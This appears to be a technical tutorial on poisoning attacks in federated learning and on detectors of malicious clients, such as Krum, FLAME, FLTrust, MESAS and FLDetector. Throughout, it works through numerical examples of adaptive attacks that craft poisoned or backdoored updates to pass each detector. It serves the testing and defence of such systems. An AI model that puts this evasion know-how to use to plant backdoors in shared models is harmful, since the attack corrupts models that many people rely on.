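# Detecting malicious models in federated learning, and testing the detectors against adaptive attackers

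## How federated learning can be poisoned and what a detector has to decide

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared global model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for a method aimed at mobile phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are useful for training but often too private to collect. Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank all use federated learning, according to *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing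 *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) lists other uses, including healthcare analysis and autonomous transport, and describes the approach as particularly beneficial where sensitivity or regulation makes it impractical to gather the data in one place.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the server has to work with whatever the clients send. Some clients may send a malicious model, one made to damage the global model or plant hidden behaviour in it. A detector is a method for identifying those clients, usually so that the server can remove them.

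### One training round

The server and its clients build the global model in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical round into five steps. The server selects some of the eligible clients. It sends them the current weights, the numbers that make up the model. Each client trains on its own data and arrives at slightly different weights. The clients report their changes to the server, which combines them. The server then applies the combined change to the global model and starts the next round. Training across phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

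What matters for detection is the update, the difference between the weights a client sends back and the weights it received. Write $w_t$ for the global model at round $t$, $w_{t+1}^k$ for the model that client $k$ arrives at, $n_k$ for the number of its training examples and $n$ for the total over all clients in the round. FedAvg (federated averaging), the method of McMahan and colleagues, computes

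$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t .$$

A client with twice the data counts twice as much.

In FedSGD, which is simpler than FedAvg, each client sends the server one gradient (the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise its error fastest). The server averages the gradients and takes a single step in the opposite direction. Under FedAvg, each client takes many such steps before it reports to the server. For example, a client with 600 examples that uses batches of 50 and makes 20 passes over the data takes 240 steps. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The extra steps can also make honest clients' models drift apart.

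A single client can reverse the average update. If ten honest clients with equal amounts of data would each raise a weight by 0.1, the average update is 0.1. If one of them sends −10 instead, the average becomes (9 × 0.1 − 10) / 10 = −0.91, which moves the weight in the opposite direction and about nine times as far.

The attacker can also choose what the average will be. To make it −1, the client sends −10.9. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that, in general, a single client can force any result it likes whenever the server computes a weighted sum of what it receives, however many weights the model has. Their proof assumes that the attacker knows what every other client sent, but a good estimate is easy to get. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) explains that a client can subtract its own contribution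 from the last change in the global model to find roughly what the others sent in that round.

Plain averaging (FedAvg) is still the norm. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen federated learning platforms and simulators from industry and academia. All fourteen offer FedAvg, and the list shows no security guarantee for eleven of them.

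### What an attacker changes, and to what end

An attacker who controls a client can corrupt its training data or the update it sends. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the client's training examples, for instance by swapping their labels, and lets the ordinary training program run. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly and can ignore the training program. Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning because it always ends in a changed update. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger, though they knew of no formal proof. However, data poisoning may be possible on many more clients, since the attacker only needs to influence how they collect data.

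Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack lowers the global model's accuracy on all inputs. Much of the literature calls such attacks Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything. A backdoor attack makes the global model err only on inputs the attacker chooses. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model then classifies any green car with that mark as a bird. Some backdoors need no mark, in which case the model classifies every green car as a bird.

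Backdoor attacks reduce accuracy less than untargeted attacks because they affect only some inputs, and Khan and colleagues call them much weaker for that reason. But backdoors tend to be harder to detect, since a successful untargeted attack lowers the global model's accuracy and a backdoor may leave it unchanged. Avent and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhagoji and others in which attackers with 10% of the devices planted a backdoor using updates that looked much like ordinary ones, even though the server was running anomaly detectors.

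### Why honest clients look suspicious

The server cannot use the obvious defence of inspecting the training data, because federated learning is designed to keep that data on the clients. Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, give this as the reason simpler detection methods fail. The server cannot even check that a client computed its update from real data. Older defences that remove poisoned examples, or prune the parts of a network that clean data never activates, need the clients' data or something very like it. The server therefore has only the updates to examine, and if the federation uses secure aggregation (cryptography that reveals only the sum of the updates), it cannot see them individually.

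An unusual update is weak evidence of an attack, because honest clients' updates also differ from one another. They would be roughly alike if each client held a random sample from one common pool (independent and identically distributed, or IID, data), but federated data is mostly non-IID. The data on one person's phone does not represent the data on all phones. As McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID case, a model's error on one client's data may be an arbitrarily bad guide to its error overall. A children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals, for example, will send an unusual update in every round even though it is honest. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* lists four causes of a deviating update, which can look alike to the server: a software bug, a transmission error, legitimately different data, and malice.

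Defences that work on IID data can fail on non-IID data. *LEGATO* (2021) tested two well-known defences, Krum and the coordinate-wise median, with 25 clients that each held 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Both defences dealt with malicious clients when the data was IID but failed badly when each client held images of a single digit. That split is more extreme than in most real federations, but defences also fail under milder ones. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (2023) found two kinds of failure on non-IID data from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when 20% of clients were malicious. Some defences let many more malicious gradients into the aggregate than they had on IID data. Others kept the malicious gradients out but also discarded some honest ones, and still lost accuracy.

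Attackers can exploit the spread. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, built new attacks for non-IID data that got past existing defences, most of which assumed that clients hold identical data. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 200 papers in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* and still list non-IID data among the factors that amplify poisoning and undermine robust defences.

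Dedicated detectors also struggle with non-IID data. *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) flags clients whose updates keep departing from what their own history predicts. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports experiments in which FLDetector could not accurately identify the malicious clients in many cases, and attributes this to non-IID data.

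How much a server can learn about a client depends on the kind of federation. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them. The server can identify each one, and generally all of them join every round. In a cross-device federation, the clients are phones or other devices, and Avent and colleagues put their number at up to ten billion. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 for a round, and 5% or more drop out before it ends. The server has no identifiers for individual clients and will probably never select the same one twice. A cross-silo server can therefore compare a client's update with its earlier ones, while a cross-device server usually has only a single update from each client.

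One malicious client may not matter among millions, but among ten hospitals it can do enormous harm in every round. The most prominent production systems are cross-device, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), so a detector that relies on a client's history has little history to use in those systems.

### The verdict and its two errors

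The detector's task is a classification. For each client it computes a number, the detection score, compares that number with a threshold or with the scores of the other clients, and labels the client malicious or benign. It can be wrong in two ways, and each has its rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{benign clients flagged as malicious}}{\text{all benign clients}}, \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{\text{malicious clients passed as benign}}{\text{all malicious clients}} .$$

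Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and a detector flags 16 malicious clients and 8 benign ones. Its false positive rate (FPR) is 8/80, or 10%, and its false negative rate (FNR) is 4/20, or 20%. A stricter threshold lowers the FNR and tends to raise the FPR.

A false negative leaves an attacker's update in the average, and one malicious client can be enough to poison the global model. A false positive discards honest data, and because detectors look for unusual updates, they tend to discard data that no other client has. If the server drops the children's hospital in every round, the global model never learns much about children. Avent and colleagues describe this as a tension between robustness and fairness. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) also says that existing detectors often misclassify benign clients as malicious, especially when untargeted and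 targeted attacks occur together. That paper proposes a rival detector, so its criticism may be biased, but the non-IID experiments above are consistent with it.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of bad updates, without identifying who sent them. In the example with ten clients, the median of nine values of 0.1 and one of −10 is 0.1, so the attack has no effect. However, according to *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022), such rules tolerate malicious clients rather than tell them apart from normal ones, so small harms may accumulate over time. Zhang and colleagues also say that these rules withstand only a small number of malicious clients.

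Some methods combine detection with robust aggregation. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, scores each client by summing the squared distances from its update to the $n - f - 2$ nearest updates, where $n$ is here the number of clients and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the rule must withstand. The update with the lowest score becomes the result of the round. The score works like a detection score, and Khan and colleagues class Krum as a filter that removes entire malicious updates. However, a rejected update is not necessarily malicious. With ten clients of whom one is malicious, Krum rejects nine updates, and at least eight of those are honest. *FLDetector* separates the two steps more clearly by removing the clients it flags and then leaving a robust rule to combine the remaining updates.

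### Attackers who know the detector

An off-the-shelf attack is a published attack that the tester runs unchanged. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector under test and tuned to pass it while still doing harm. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified and limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows and controls). If the designers then change the defence, the attacker may start again on the new version. An adaptive attacker differs from what Avent and colleagues call a dynamic attacker, who can change the attack during training but may know nothing about the detector.

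A detector's good record against attackers who ignore it is little evidence that it will stop attackers who study it. In the ten-client example, a detector might flag any update more than 1 away from the median. It catches the client that sends −10 every time, so its FNR against that attacker is zero. An attacker who knows the rule can send −0.8 instead. This is 0.9 from the median, so the detector passes it, and the average drops from 0.1 to 0.01. One client in ten can therefore nearly stop the training of that weight, and can do so again in the next round. The FNR against the first attacker doesn't measure this harm, which depends on the threshold. Non-IID data forces the server to set a looser threshold so that it doesn't flag honest clients with unusual data, such as the children's hospital, and this lets the attacker send more harmful updates undetected.

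Even researchers who attack their own defences tend to test them too weakly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the original papers had attempted adaptive attacks. Those defences protected trained models against altered inputs, so the count does not apply to federated learning. Weak testing seems to be a problem there too. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on federated defences and found that about 40% used simplistic attacks.

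## Detectors that compare the updates of one round

The detectors in this section look only at the updates that arrive in a single round. They need no record of a client's past, so they can also run in cross-device federations. An attacker who targets a particular detector starts from what it measures, so before running anything, a tester has to identify the detection score and the assumption that makes an unusual score a sign of malice.

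### Distance to the nearest updates

Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues that keeps only the lowest-scoring update, rests on the assumption that honest updates lie close together. In symbols, the score of client $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$, for $n$ clients and an assumed $f$ attackers.

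Suppose that five clients send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, and that the server assumes one client is malicious. Each score then uses the 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbours of 0.9 are 1.0 and 1.1, so its score is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The update 1.2 also scores 0.05, while 1.0 and 1.1 score 0.02 each. The update 5.0 is 3.8 and 3.9 away from its nearest neighbours, so its score is 14.44 + 15.21 = 29.65, almost 600 times the highest honest score.

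If the attacker sends 1.3 instead, the update's neighbours are 1.2 and 1.1, and its score is 0.05, the same as that of the honest 0.9. No threshold on this score can separate the two. If the server used the scores as a filter and averaged the updates that passed, the 1.3 would raise the average from 1.05 to 1.10. The attacker gives up most of the damage in order to pass, since the 5.0 would have raised the average to 1.84 if it had been included.

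Krum counts only the nearest neighbours because two colluding attackers could exploit a score that summed the squared distances to all other updates. One attacker could send an extreme update that pulls the overall average away from the honest updates, and the other could send exactly that average. The average has the smallest possible sum of squared distances to all the updates, so Krum would select the second attacker's update.

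The server needs no data to run Krum, but it does need a value for $f$. The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, so with 100 clients the server can allow for at most 48 attackers. It usually has no way to know the true number. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what a wrong guess costs for a family of robust rules that includes Krum. A rule built for too few attackers can have an arbitrarily large error. Their example is the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging, so that any further extreme values stay in. If the guess $\hat{f}$ is at least as high as the true number $f$, the worst-case squared error of even the best rule is proportional to

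$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n - f - \hat{f}}$$

times the spread of the honest updates. With 100 clients and no attackers, a guess of 10 gives 10/90, or 0.11, and a guess of 40 gives 40/60, or 0.67. The more cautious server accepts a bound six times as high.

Neither Krum nor m-Krum, a variant that Blanchard and colleagues also describe, identifies attackers. In m-Krum, the server uses Krum to select one update, removes it from the candidates, and repeats this until it has $m$ updates to average. A tester can treat the clients that were not selected as flagged, but the setting of $m$ determines their number, whether or not anyone attacked.

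The neighbour count is also worth checking in the code, because published versions differ. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a variant that leaves out the $f$ furthest updates, while the original leaves out $f + 1$. In the five-client example, the variant uses three neighbours, and the update of 5.0 scores 45.65.

### Why honest diversity hides small deviations

An attacker can go further unnoticed when the honest updates are further apart. Suppose the four honest clients send 0.3, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.8. Their average is still 1.05, but the gaps between them are five times as wide. An attacker who sends 0.4 now has 0.3 and 0.8 as neighbours and scores 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. This is the lowest of the five scores, so Krum selects the malicious update as the result of the round. The honest client that sent 1.8 has the highest score, 1.25, so a server that removed the worst scorer would remove an honest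 client. Against the original honest updates, the same 0.4 would have scored 0.61 and stood out clearly.

The guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues proved for Krum assumes that honest gradients are IID and that the true gradient is longer than the typical deviation of an honest one multiplied by a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$. For five clients, one of them an attacker, the factor is about 4.2. The closely spaced honest updates deviate from their average by about 0.11, and 4.2 × 0.11 is about 0.47, which is less than the gradient's length of 1.05, so the condition holds. The widely spaced ones deviate by about 0.56, which gives about 2.4, so the condition fails. For 100 clients with 20 attackers, the factor is about 36, which makes the condition much harder to meet. Larger training batches shrink the random part of the deviation but cannot remove differences between the clients' data.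 *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves more generally that Krum can select a malicious update when the honest gradients are far enough apart.

When clients hold different kinds of data, Krum makes the global model less accurate even when nobody attacks, because the model learns from only one client per round. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients that held different mixtures of the ten classes. Without an attack, the global model misclassified 54% of the test images under Krum and 16% under plain averaging.

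An informed attacker would exploit the assumption that an update close to others is honest. Several malicious clients can send nearly identical updates at the edge of the honest group, so that each update has close neighbours. This edge is further from the group's centre when the honest clients are more diverse.

### Direction instead of distance

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, compare the directions of the updates. Their measure is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two updates:

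$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_j \rVert} .$$

The cosine distance between two updates is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. An attacker who multiplies an update by ten to give it more weight doesn't change this distance, so scaling neither helps nor hurts the attacker at this step.

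The server computes the distance between every pair of clients' updates and passes the results to HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and labels the rest as outliers. FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to just over half the clients, for example 51 out of 100, so at most one cluster can form. The server removes every client outside it. HDBSCAN derives the cluster's boundary from how densely the updates lie in that round, so there is no fixed limit on the angle.

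Earlier detectors split the clients into two groups and removed the smaller one. That rule removes honest clients whenever nobody attacks. Attackers can also exploit it by having some malicious clients send random models as decoys. The decoys form the smaller group, and the backdoored models end up in the larger group with the honest ones. FLAME treats each unusual client as a separate outlier, so decoys don't protect the backdoored models.

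FLAME works without clean data or an estimate of the number of attackers, but most clients must be honest. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, its filter accepted every client when exactly half were malicious, and accepted mostly malicious clients when more than half were.

An adaptive attacker would target the filter's assumption that a harmful update points away from the majority. Nguyen and colleagues concede that attackers control this angle and can make a poisoned model arbitrarily hard to detect. They therefore use the filter only against the updates with the largest effect. The server then shortens every remaining update longer than the median length, averages the updates, and adds random noise to the global model to erase what is left of a backdoor.

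FLAME's own experiments show how much its defense depends on clipping and noise. In one test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that no gap separated malicious from honest updates. With the filter alone, the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was 100%. None of the clients that the filter removed was malicious, and only a third of the models it kept were honest. Adding clipping and noise reduced the ASR to zero, although the filter was hardly any better at finding the attackers. On strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, FLAME also missed poisoned models, but the noise still suppressed the backdoor. A low ASR for FLAME as a whole is therefore little evidence that its detector works, and a tester has to score the filter separately.

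The noise that FLAME adds does not always stop a backdoor either. In *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) ran FLAME with 20 clients that held IID images. Nine of the clients were malicious and planted a backdoor triggered by a pattern of pixels. The ASR was 43% under plain averaging, 79% under FLAME and 84% under Krum. A filter that removes honest updates can make an attack worse, because malicious updates then make up a larger share of those that remain. Krauß and Dmitrienko propose a rival detector, so their choice of test may favour it. But Nguyen and colleagues, who reported complete success for FLAME against a different backdoor attack, saw the same effect in other defences.

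Implementations of FLAME may also measure different angles. Nguyen and colleagues describe comparing updates, but their formula and algorithm use the clients' complete models. *FLAIRS* (2023), a version for reprogrammable chips, subtracts the global model first and compares the updates. Complete models all contain the same global model, so the angle between them can be small even when the updates point in opposite directions. Suppose the global model has weights (10, 0) and two clients send updates of (0, 1) and (0, −1). The cosine distance between the updates is 2, but between the complete models, (10, 1) and (10, −1), it is only 0.02. An attack tuned against one version may therefore behave differently against the other.

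### A trusted reference update

Krum and FLAME can only compare clients with one another, so a large enough group of attackers can pass for the norm. FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, gives the server a reference of its own. The server collects a small clean data set, which they call the root dataset, and trains on it in every round just as a client would. The result is a server update $\Delta_0$. The score of client $i$ is

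$$TS_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right),$$

the cosine similarity between the client's update and the server's, with negative values set to zero. The server then rescales every client's update to the length of its own and averages the updates, using the scores as weights.

Both steps limit the attacker's influence. An update that points against the server's update gets no weight, and a very long update counts no more than a short one in the same direction. When Cao and colleagues allowed negative scores in a test on MNIST digits, the error rate rose from 5% to 28% even without an attack.

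FLTrust lowers clients' weights rather than labeling them malicious or benign, and only a weight of zero amounts to removal. To compute its FPR, a tester must define which clients count as flagged. Krauß and Dmitrienko, for example, count a client with zero weight as rejected.

FLTrust needs neither an estimate of the number of attackers nor an honest majority, but it depends on the root data. Cao and colleagues used 100 examples by default and consider that affordable, since a company can pay people to label some images. Google had its employees type on Gboard to create clean data for word prediction. One hundred examples are too few to replace the clients' data. A model trained on them alone had an error rate of 21% on MNIST, compared with 5% for FLTrust. The root data also has to resemble the clients' data overall. The formal guarantee covers any number of malicious clients, but it assumes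 that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution.

An honest client whose data has little in common with the root data will therefore lose influence. Suppose a model has two weights and the server's update is (1, 0). A general hospital sends (0.8, 0.6) and gets a score of 0.8. A children's hospital sends (0, 1), which is at right angles to the server's update, and gets a score of zero. Its data then has no effect on the global model in that round, just as if the server had flagged the hospital.

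The same example shows what an informed attacker would target. FLTrust assumes that an update is benign to the extent that it agrees with the server's direction, so the attacker can agree with the server on the first weight and do harm on the second. An attacker who sends (0.6, −0.8) gets a score of 0.6. The weighted average is then

$$\frac{0.8\,(0.8,\,0.6) + 0.6\,(0.6,\,-0.8)}{0.8 + 0.6} \approx (0.71,\; 0).$$

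The attacker has cancelled the general hospital's change to the second weight. A real model has millions of weights, so there are many directions in which the server's update gives no guidance.

Krauß and Dmitrienko found that FLTrust weakened most of their backdoors but assigned tiny weights, mostly between 0.001 and 0.03, even to honest clients. They conclude that this slows training. However, Cao and colleagues' formula divides the weights by their sum, so small weights alone should not shrink the average. If the reported weights are the values before this division, honest updates were almost at right angles to the server's update (a cosine of 0.03 corresponds to 88 degrees). FLTrust would then have another weakness, because at such angles a slight change of direction can multiply a client's weight or reduce it to zero.

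### Learning what an honest update looks like

One clean update per round gives a detector little to compare against. Li, Cheng and colleagues (*Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, 2020) instead train a detection model on many honest updates before federated training starts, then flag clients whose updates the model cannot reproduce.

The server first trains the federation's model centrally on public data and saves the weights after every step. A full set of weights is too large to work with, so the server keeps a random sample of them. It then uses these samples to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code (100 numbers in the experiments) and tries to rebuild the input from that code. The autoencoder learns the features of honest training and rebuilds unfamiliar updates badly. In each round, the server scores each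 client by its reconstruction error, the difference between the client's update and the rebuilt version. It excludes every client whose error is above the mean for that round and averages the remaining updates. Unlike Krum and FLTrust, this method explicitly classifies each client as honest or malicious.

Honest clients with unusual data also produce unfamiliar updates. Li and colleagues assume that unusual data shifts an update much less than an attack does, and their experiments support this for the attacks they tested. The data was non-IID, with most clients in the MNIST test holding only two digits. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged clients that are malicious with the share of malicious clients that are flagged, and equal 1 for a perfect detector. Their detector scored at least 0.97 when attackers reversed the signs of their updates or added random noise, and between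 0.87 and 1.00 against backdoors.

The test conditions were favourable to the detector. Reversing an update or adding strong noise changes it drastically, so detecting these attacks does not show that the detector can find small deviations. Li and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on the test portions of the same data sets that the clients used, and a real server is unlikely to find public data that close to its clients' own.

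They argue that an attacker who stays close to honest updates can't do much harm, because averaging dilutes small changes. But in their theorem, which covers a simple linear model, the damage depends on both the size of the malicious change and the attackers' share of the total weight in the average, so a large group of attackers can make up for small individual changes. If 30 of 100 clients each shift a model parameter by 0.1, the average moves by 0.03, and it can move again in every later round.

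Attackers can also manipulate the threshold. Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that the server sets the threshold only after all the updates have arrived, so that attackers cannot know it in advance. But the threshold is the mean error, and attackers can raise it without knowing its value, by sacrificing one malicious client to protect another. Suppose four honest clients have errors of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious ones have errors of 2.0 and 20. The mean is about 4.4, so the server removes the client with the error of 20 and accepts the other malicious client. Without the client it removed, the mean would be 1.24 and the server would catch the remaining attacker.

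The same rule removes honest clients even when nobody attacks, because some client's error is above the mean unless all the errors are equal. The mean of the four honest errors is 1.05, so the server drops two of the four. Li and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy when all clients were honest, but accuracy over all the data can stay high even if the server repeatedly drops a few unusual clients.

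### Several statistics at once

An attacker who knows that a detector uses a single score can tune an update so that the score looks normal. MESAS, the detector of Krauß and Dmitrienko, uses six statistics, chosen so that correcting one is likely to disturb another. Four compare a client's model with the global model: the Euclidean distance, the cosine distance, and the largest and smallest non-zero changes in any weight. The other two are the variance of the weights and the number of weights that rose during training. The server calculates each statistic for the complete model and for every layer, because a backdoor may be concentrated in one layer.

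The cosine distance here is between complete models, so scaling an update changes it. If the global model is again (10, 0), a client with the update (0, 1) arrives at (10, 1), about 6 degrees from the global model. If the attacker multiplies the update by ten, the model becomes (10, 10), at 45 degrees. The count of rising weights separates models that lie at the same angle but on different sides of the global model. The count is also awkward for an attacker to train against, because neural networks learn by following gradients and the count has none. It stays constant until a weight changes from falling to rising.

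For each statistic, MESAS takes the median over all clients and checks whether the values above it are distributed like those below it. Suppose seven clients have Euclidean distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The median is 1.3. The three lower values differ from it by 0.2 on average, and the three higher values by 0.8. MESAS runs three statistical tests on these two lists of differences, comparing their means, variances and overall distributions. It also checks for values more than three standard deviations out. If any check is significant, a clustering algorithm splits the values into two groups, here the lowest four and the highest three, and MESAS marks the smaller group as malicious. After checking all the statistics, the server removes the marked clients and repeats the process with the rest until no check finds anything.

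MESAS flags specific clients as malicious without needing clean data or an estimate of the number of attackers. Like FLAME, it needs an honest majority in every round, because it always treats the larger group as benign.

Honest clients with unusual data can produce the same statistics as attackers. If the three clients with distances above 2 were children's hospitals, that statistic would be the same. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS on what they call inter-client non-IID data, where each client has its own random mixture of classes and may lack some classes entirely. The ASR was 77% without a defence, 2% with MESAS and at least 52% with each of the other defences they tested. They say that nobody had evaluated a defence on such data before, although Li and colleagues had already used clients whose data were mostly examples of two digits.

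A detector can achieve a low ASR while discarding most of the honest clients, as MESAS did in one experiment. It stopped a clean-label backdoor, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, but rejected 81% of the honest clients, or nine out of eleven. (Krauß and Dmitrienko report this as a false negative rate, because they treat a benign client as the positive case.) They attribute it to a rare coincidence in which almost half the clients were malicious and one honest client was an outlier. The FPR also needs checking because MESAS runs three tests on each of six statistics, which makes 18 tests for the complete model alone. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 60% of attack-free rounds would have at least one. The real tests are related and the threshold may be stricter, so this figure is only a rough guide, but a tester should run MESAS on honest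 clients alone before running any attack.

An adaptive attacker would target MESAS's assumption that no harmful update can look ordinary on all six of its statistics at once. Krauß and Dmitrienko report that MESAS withstood their attempts to make harmful updates look ordinary on several statistics together. An attacker might still find a combination they did not try, and diverse honest clients widen the range that counts as ordinary for every statistic.

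### Scores, assumptions and server needs

| Detector | Detection score | Assumption to attack | What the server needs | Effect on suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Sum of squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest updates | Honest updates lie closest together | An estimate of the number of attackers | Keeps one update and names no attackers |
| FLAME | Cosine distances between all pairs of clients, then clustering | Harmful updates point away from the majority | An honest majority | Removes outliers, then clips the rest and adds noise |
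| FLTrust | Cosine similarity to the server's own update, with negative values set to zero | Updates that agree with the server's direction are benign | A small, clean and representative data set | Lowers their weight, in some cases to zero |
| Spectral detection (Li and colleagues) | Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | Harmful updates are harder to rebuild than honest ones | Public data similar to the clients' data | Removes clients above the mean error |
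| MESAS | Six statistics, for each layer and the complete model | No harmful update looks ordinary on all six | An honest majority | Removes the smaller group, then repeats the tests |

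## Detectors that follow a client over time or test its model

A client with unusual data tends to be unusual in the same way in every round. If the server can recognise its clients from one round to the next, it can compare each client with its own past updates, so a children's hospital can pass without resembling the general hospitals. The server can also run the models on some data and check the results. Unlike comparing the updates of a single round, both approaches require stored updates, extra computation or help from the clients.

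### Predicting a client's next update

FLDetector predicts what each client will send and measures how wrong the prediction was. Zhang and colleagues write the update of client $i$ in round $t$ as a gradient, $g_i^t$. An honest client's data stays the same between rounds, so its gradient changes only because the global model has moved. The size of the change depends on how far the model moved and on the curvature of the client's error, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. The prediction is

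$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $\hat H^t$ is an estimate of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature.

A model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so the server never computes the matrix. Instead, it uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to estimate the product $\hat H^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$ from changes in the global model and the aggregated update over the last $N$ rounds. The server uses the same Hessian estimate for all clients.

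The server then measures the distance $d_i^t = \lVert \hat g_i^t - g_i^t \rVert$ between prediction and reality, divides it by the sum of all clients' distances in that round, and averages the result over the last $N$ rounds:

$$s_i^t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{r=0}^{N-1} \frac{d_i^{\,t-r}}{\sum_j d_j^{\,t-r}} .$$

Zhang and colleagues use $N = 10$ and start detection in round 50, because the first few dozen rounds can be unstable. In each round, the server first uses the gap statistic to check whether the scores form more than one group. This statistic compares how tightly the scores cluster with how tightly random numbers would. If there is only one group, the server flags no clients. Otherwise it splits the clients into two groups with $k$-means clustering, flags the group with the higher average score, removes those clients and restarts training.

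FLDetector is based on the assumption that attackers are inconsistent because they invent their updates instead of following the training procedure. However, an attacker who reverses every gradient is almost as predictable as an honest client. Suppose a model has a single weight, the curvature is 2, the global model moves by −0.1 in every round, and an honest client's last gradient was 5.0. The server predicts 5.0 + 2 × (−0.1) = 4.8, which is what the client sends. An attacker who starts reversing its gradients in this round sends −4.8, so the prediction is wrong by 9.6. In the next round, the honest gradient is 4.6 and the attacker sends −4.6. The server now predicts −4.8 − 0.2 = −5.0, so its error is only 0.4.

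An honest client with unusual data may have a prediction error almost as large as a malicious client's. If the curvature of its loss is 4, its gradient changes by −0.4 in a round while the server predicts −0.2, so the error is 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues prove that attackers who reverse their gradients in every round have higher expected scores than honest clients if the data is IID and the learning rate is small. However, the proof assumes that the attacker's previous update was honest, which is true only in the round when the attack begins. The ten-round average includes the large error from that round for ten rounds. If the attack began long before detection did, the average includes only the small errors from later rounds.

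The prediction also assumes that each client takes a single gradient step. Under FedAvg, clients take many steps on random batches, so the predictions are less accurate even for honest clients. FLDetector still found every attacker in the original tests on handwritten characters, but it did much worse in later tests.

A client that poisons its data but then runs the ordinary training program sends updates that are as predictable as an honest client's. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* concludes that FLDetector fundamentally cannot detect this kind of data poisoning.

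### Short and long histories

MUD-HoG, the method of *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, makes no predictions. It keeps two summaries of each client's gradients:

$$h_i^{\text{short}} = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{t=\tau-l}^{\tau-1} g_i^t, \qquad h_i^{\text{long}} = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1} g_i^t ,$$

where $\tau$ is the current round. The short history averages the last $l$ gradients (three in the experiments), which smooths out the chance variation of a single round. The long history is the sum of everything the client has sent.

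Adding up a client's updates over many rounds can reveal a push that is too small to see in any one round. Suppose an attacker shifts a weight by 0.05 per round, while random variation moves every client's value by about 0.1. After 40 rounds, the attacker's shifts add up to 2.0, but the random variation adds up to only about 0.63, because it partly cancels out and grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Unusual data also pushes in the same direction every round, so the children's hospital's summed updates would stand out too.

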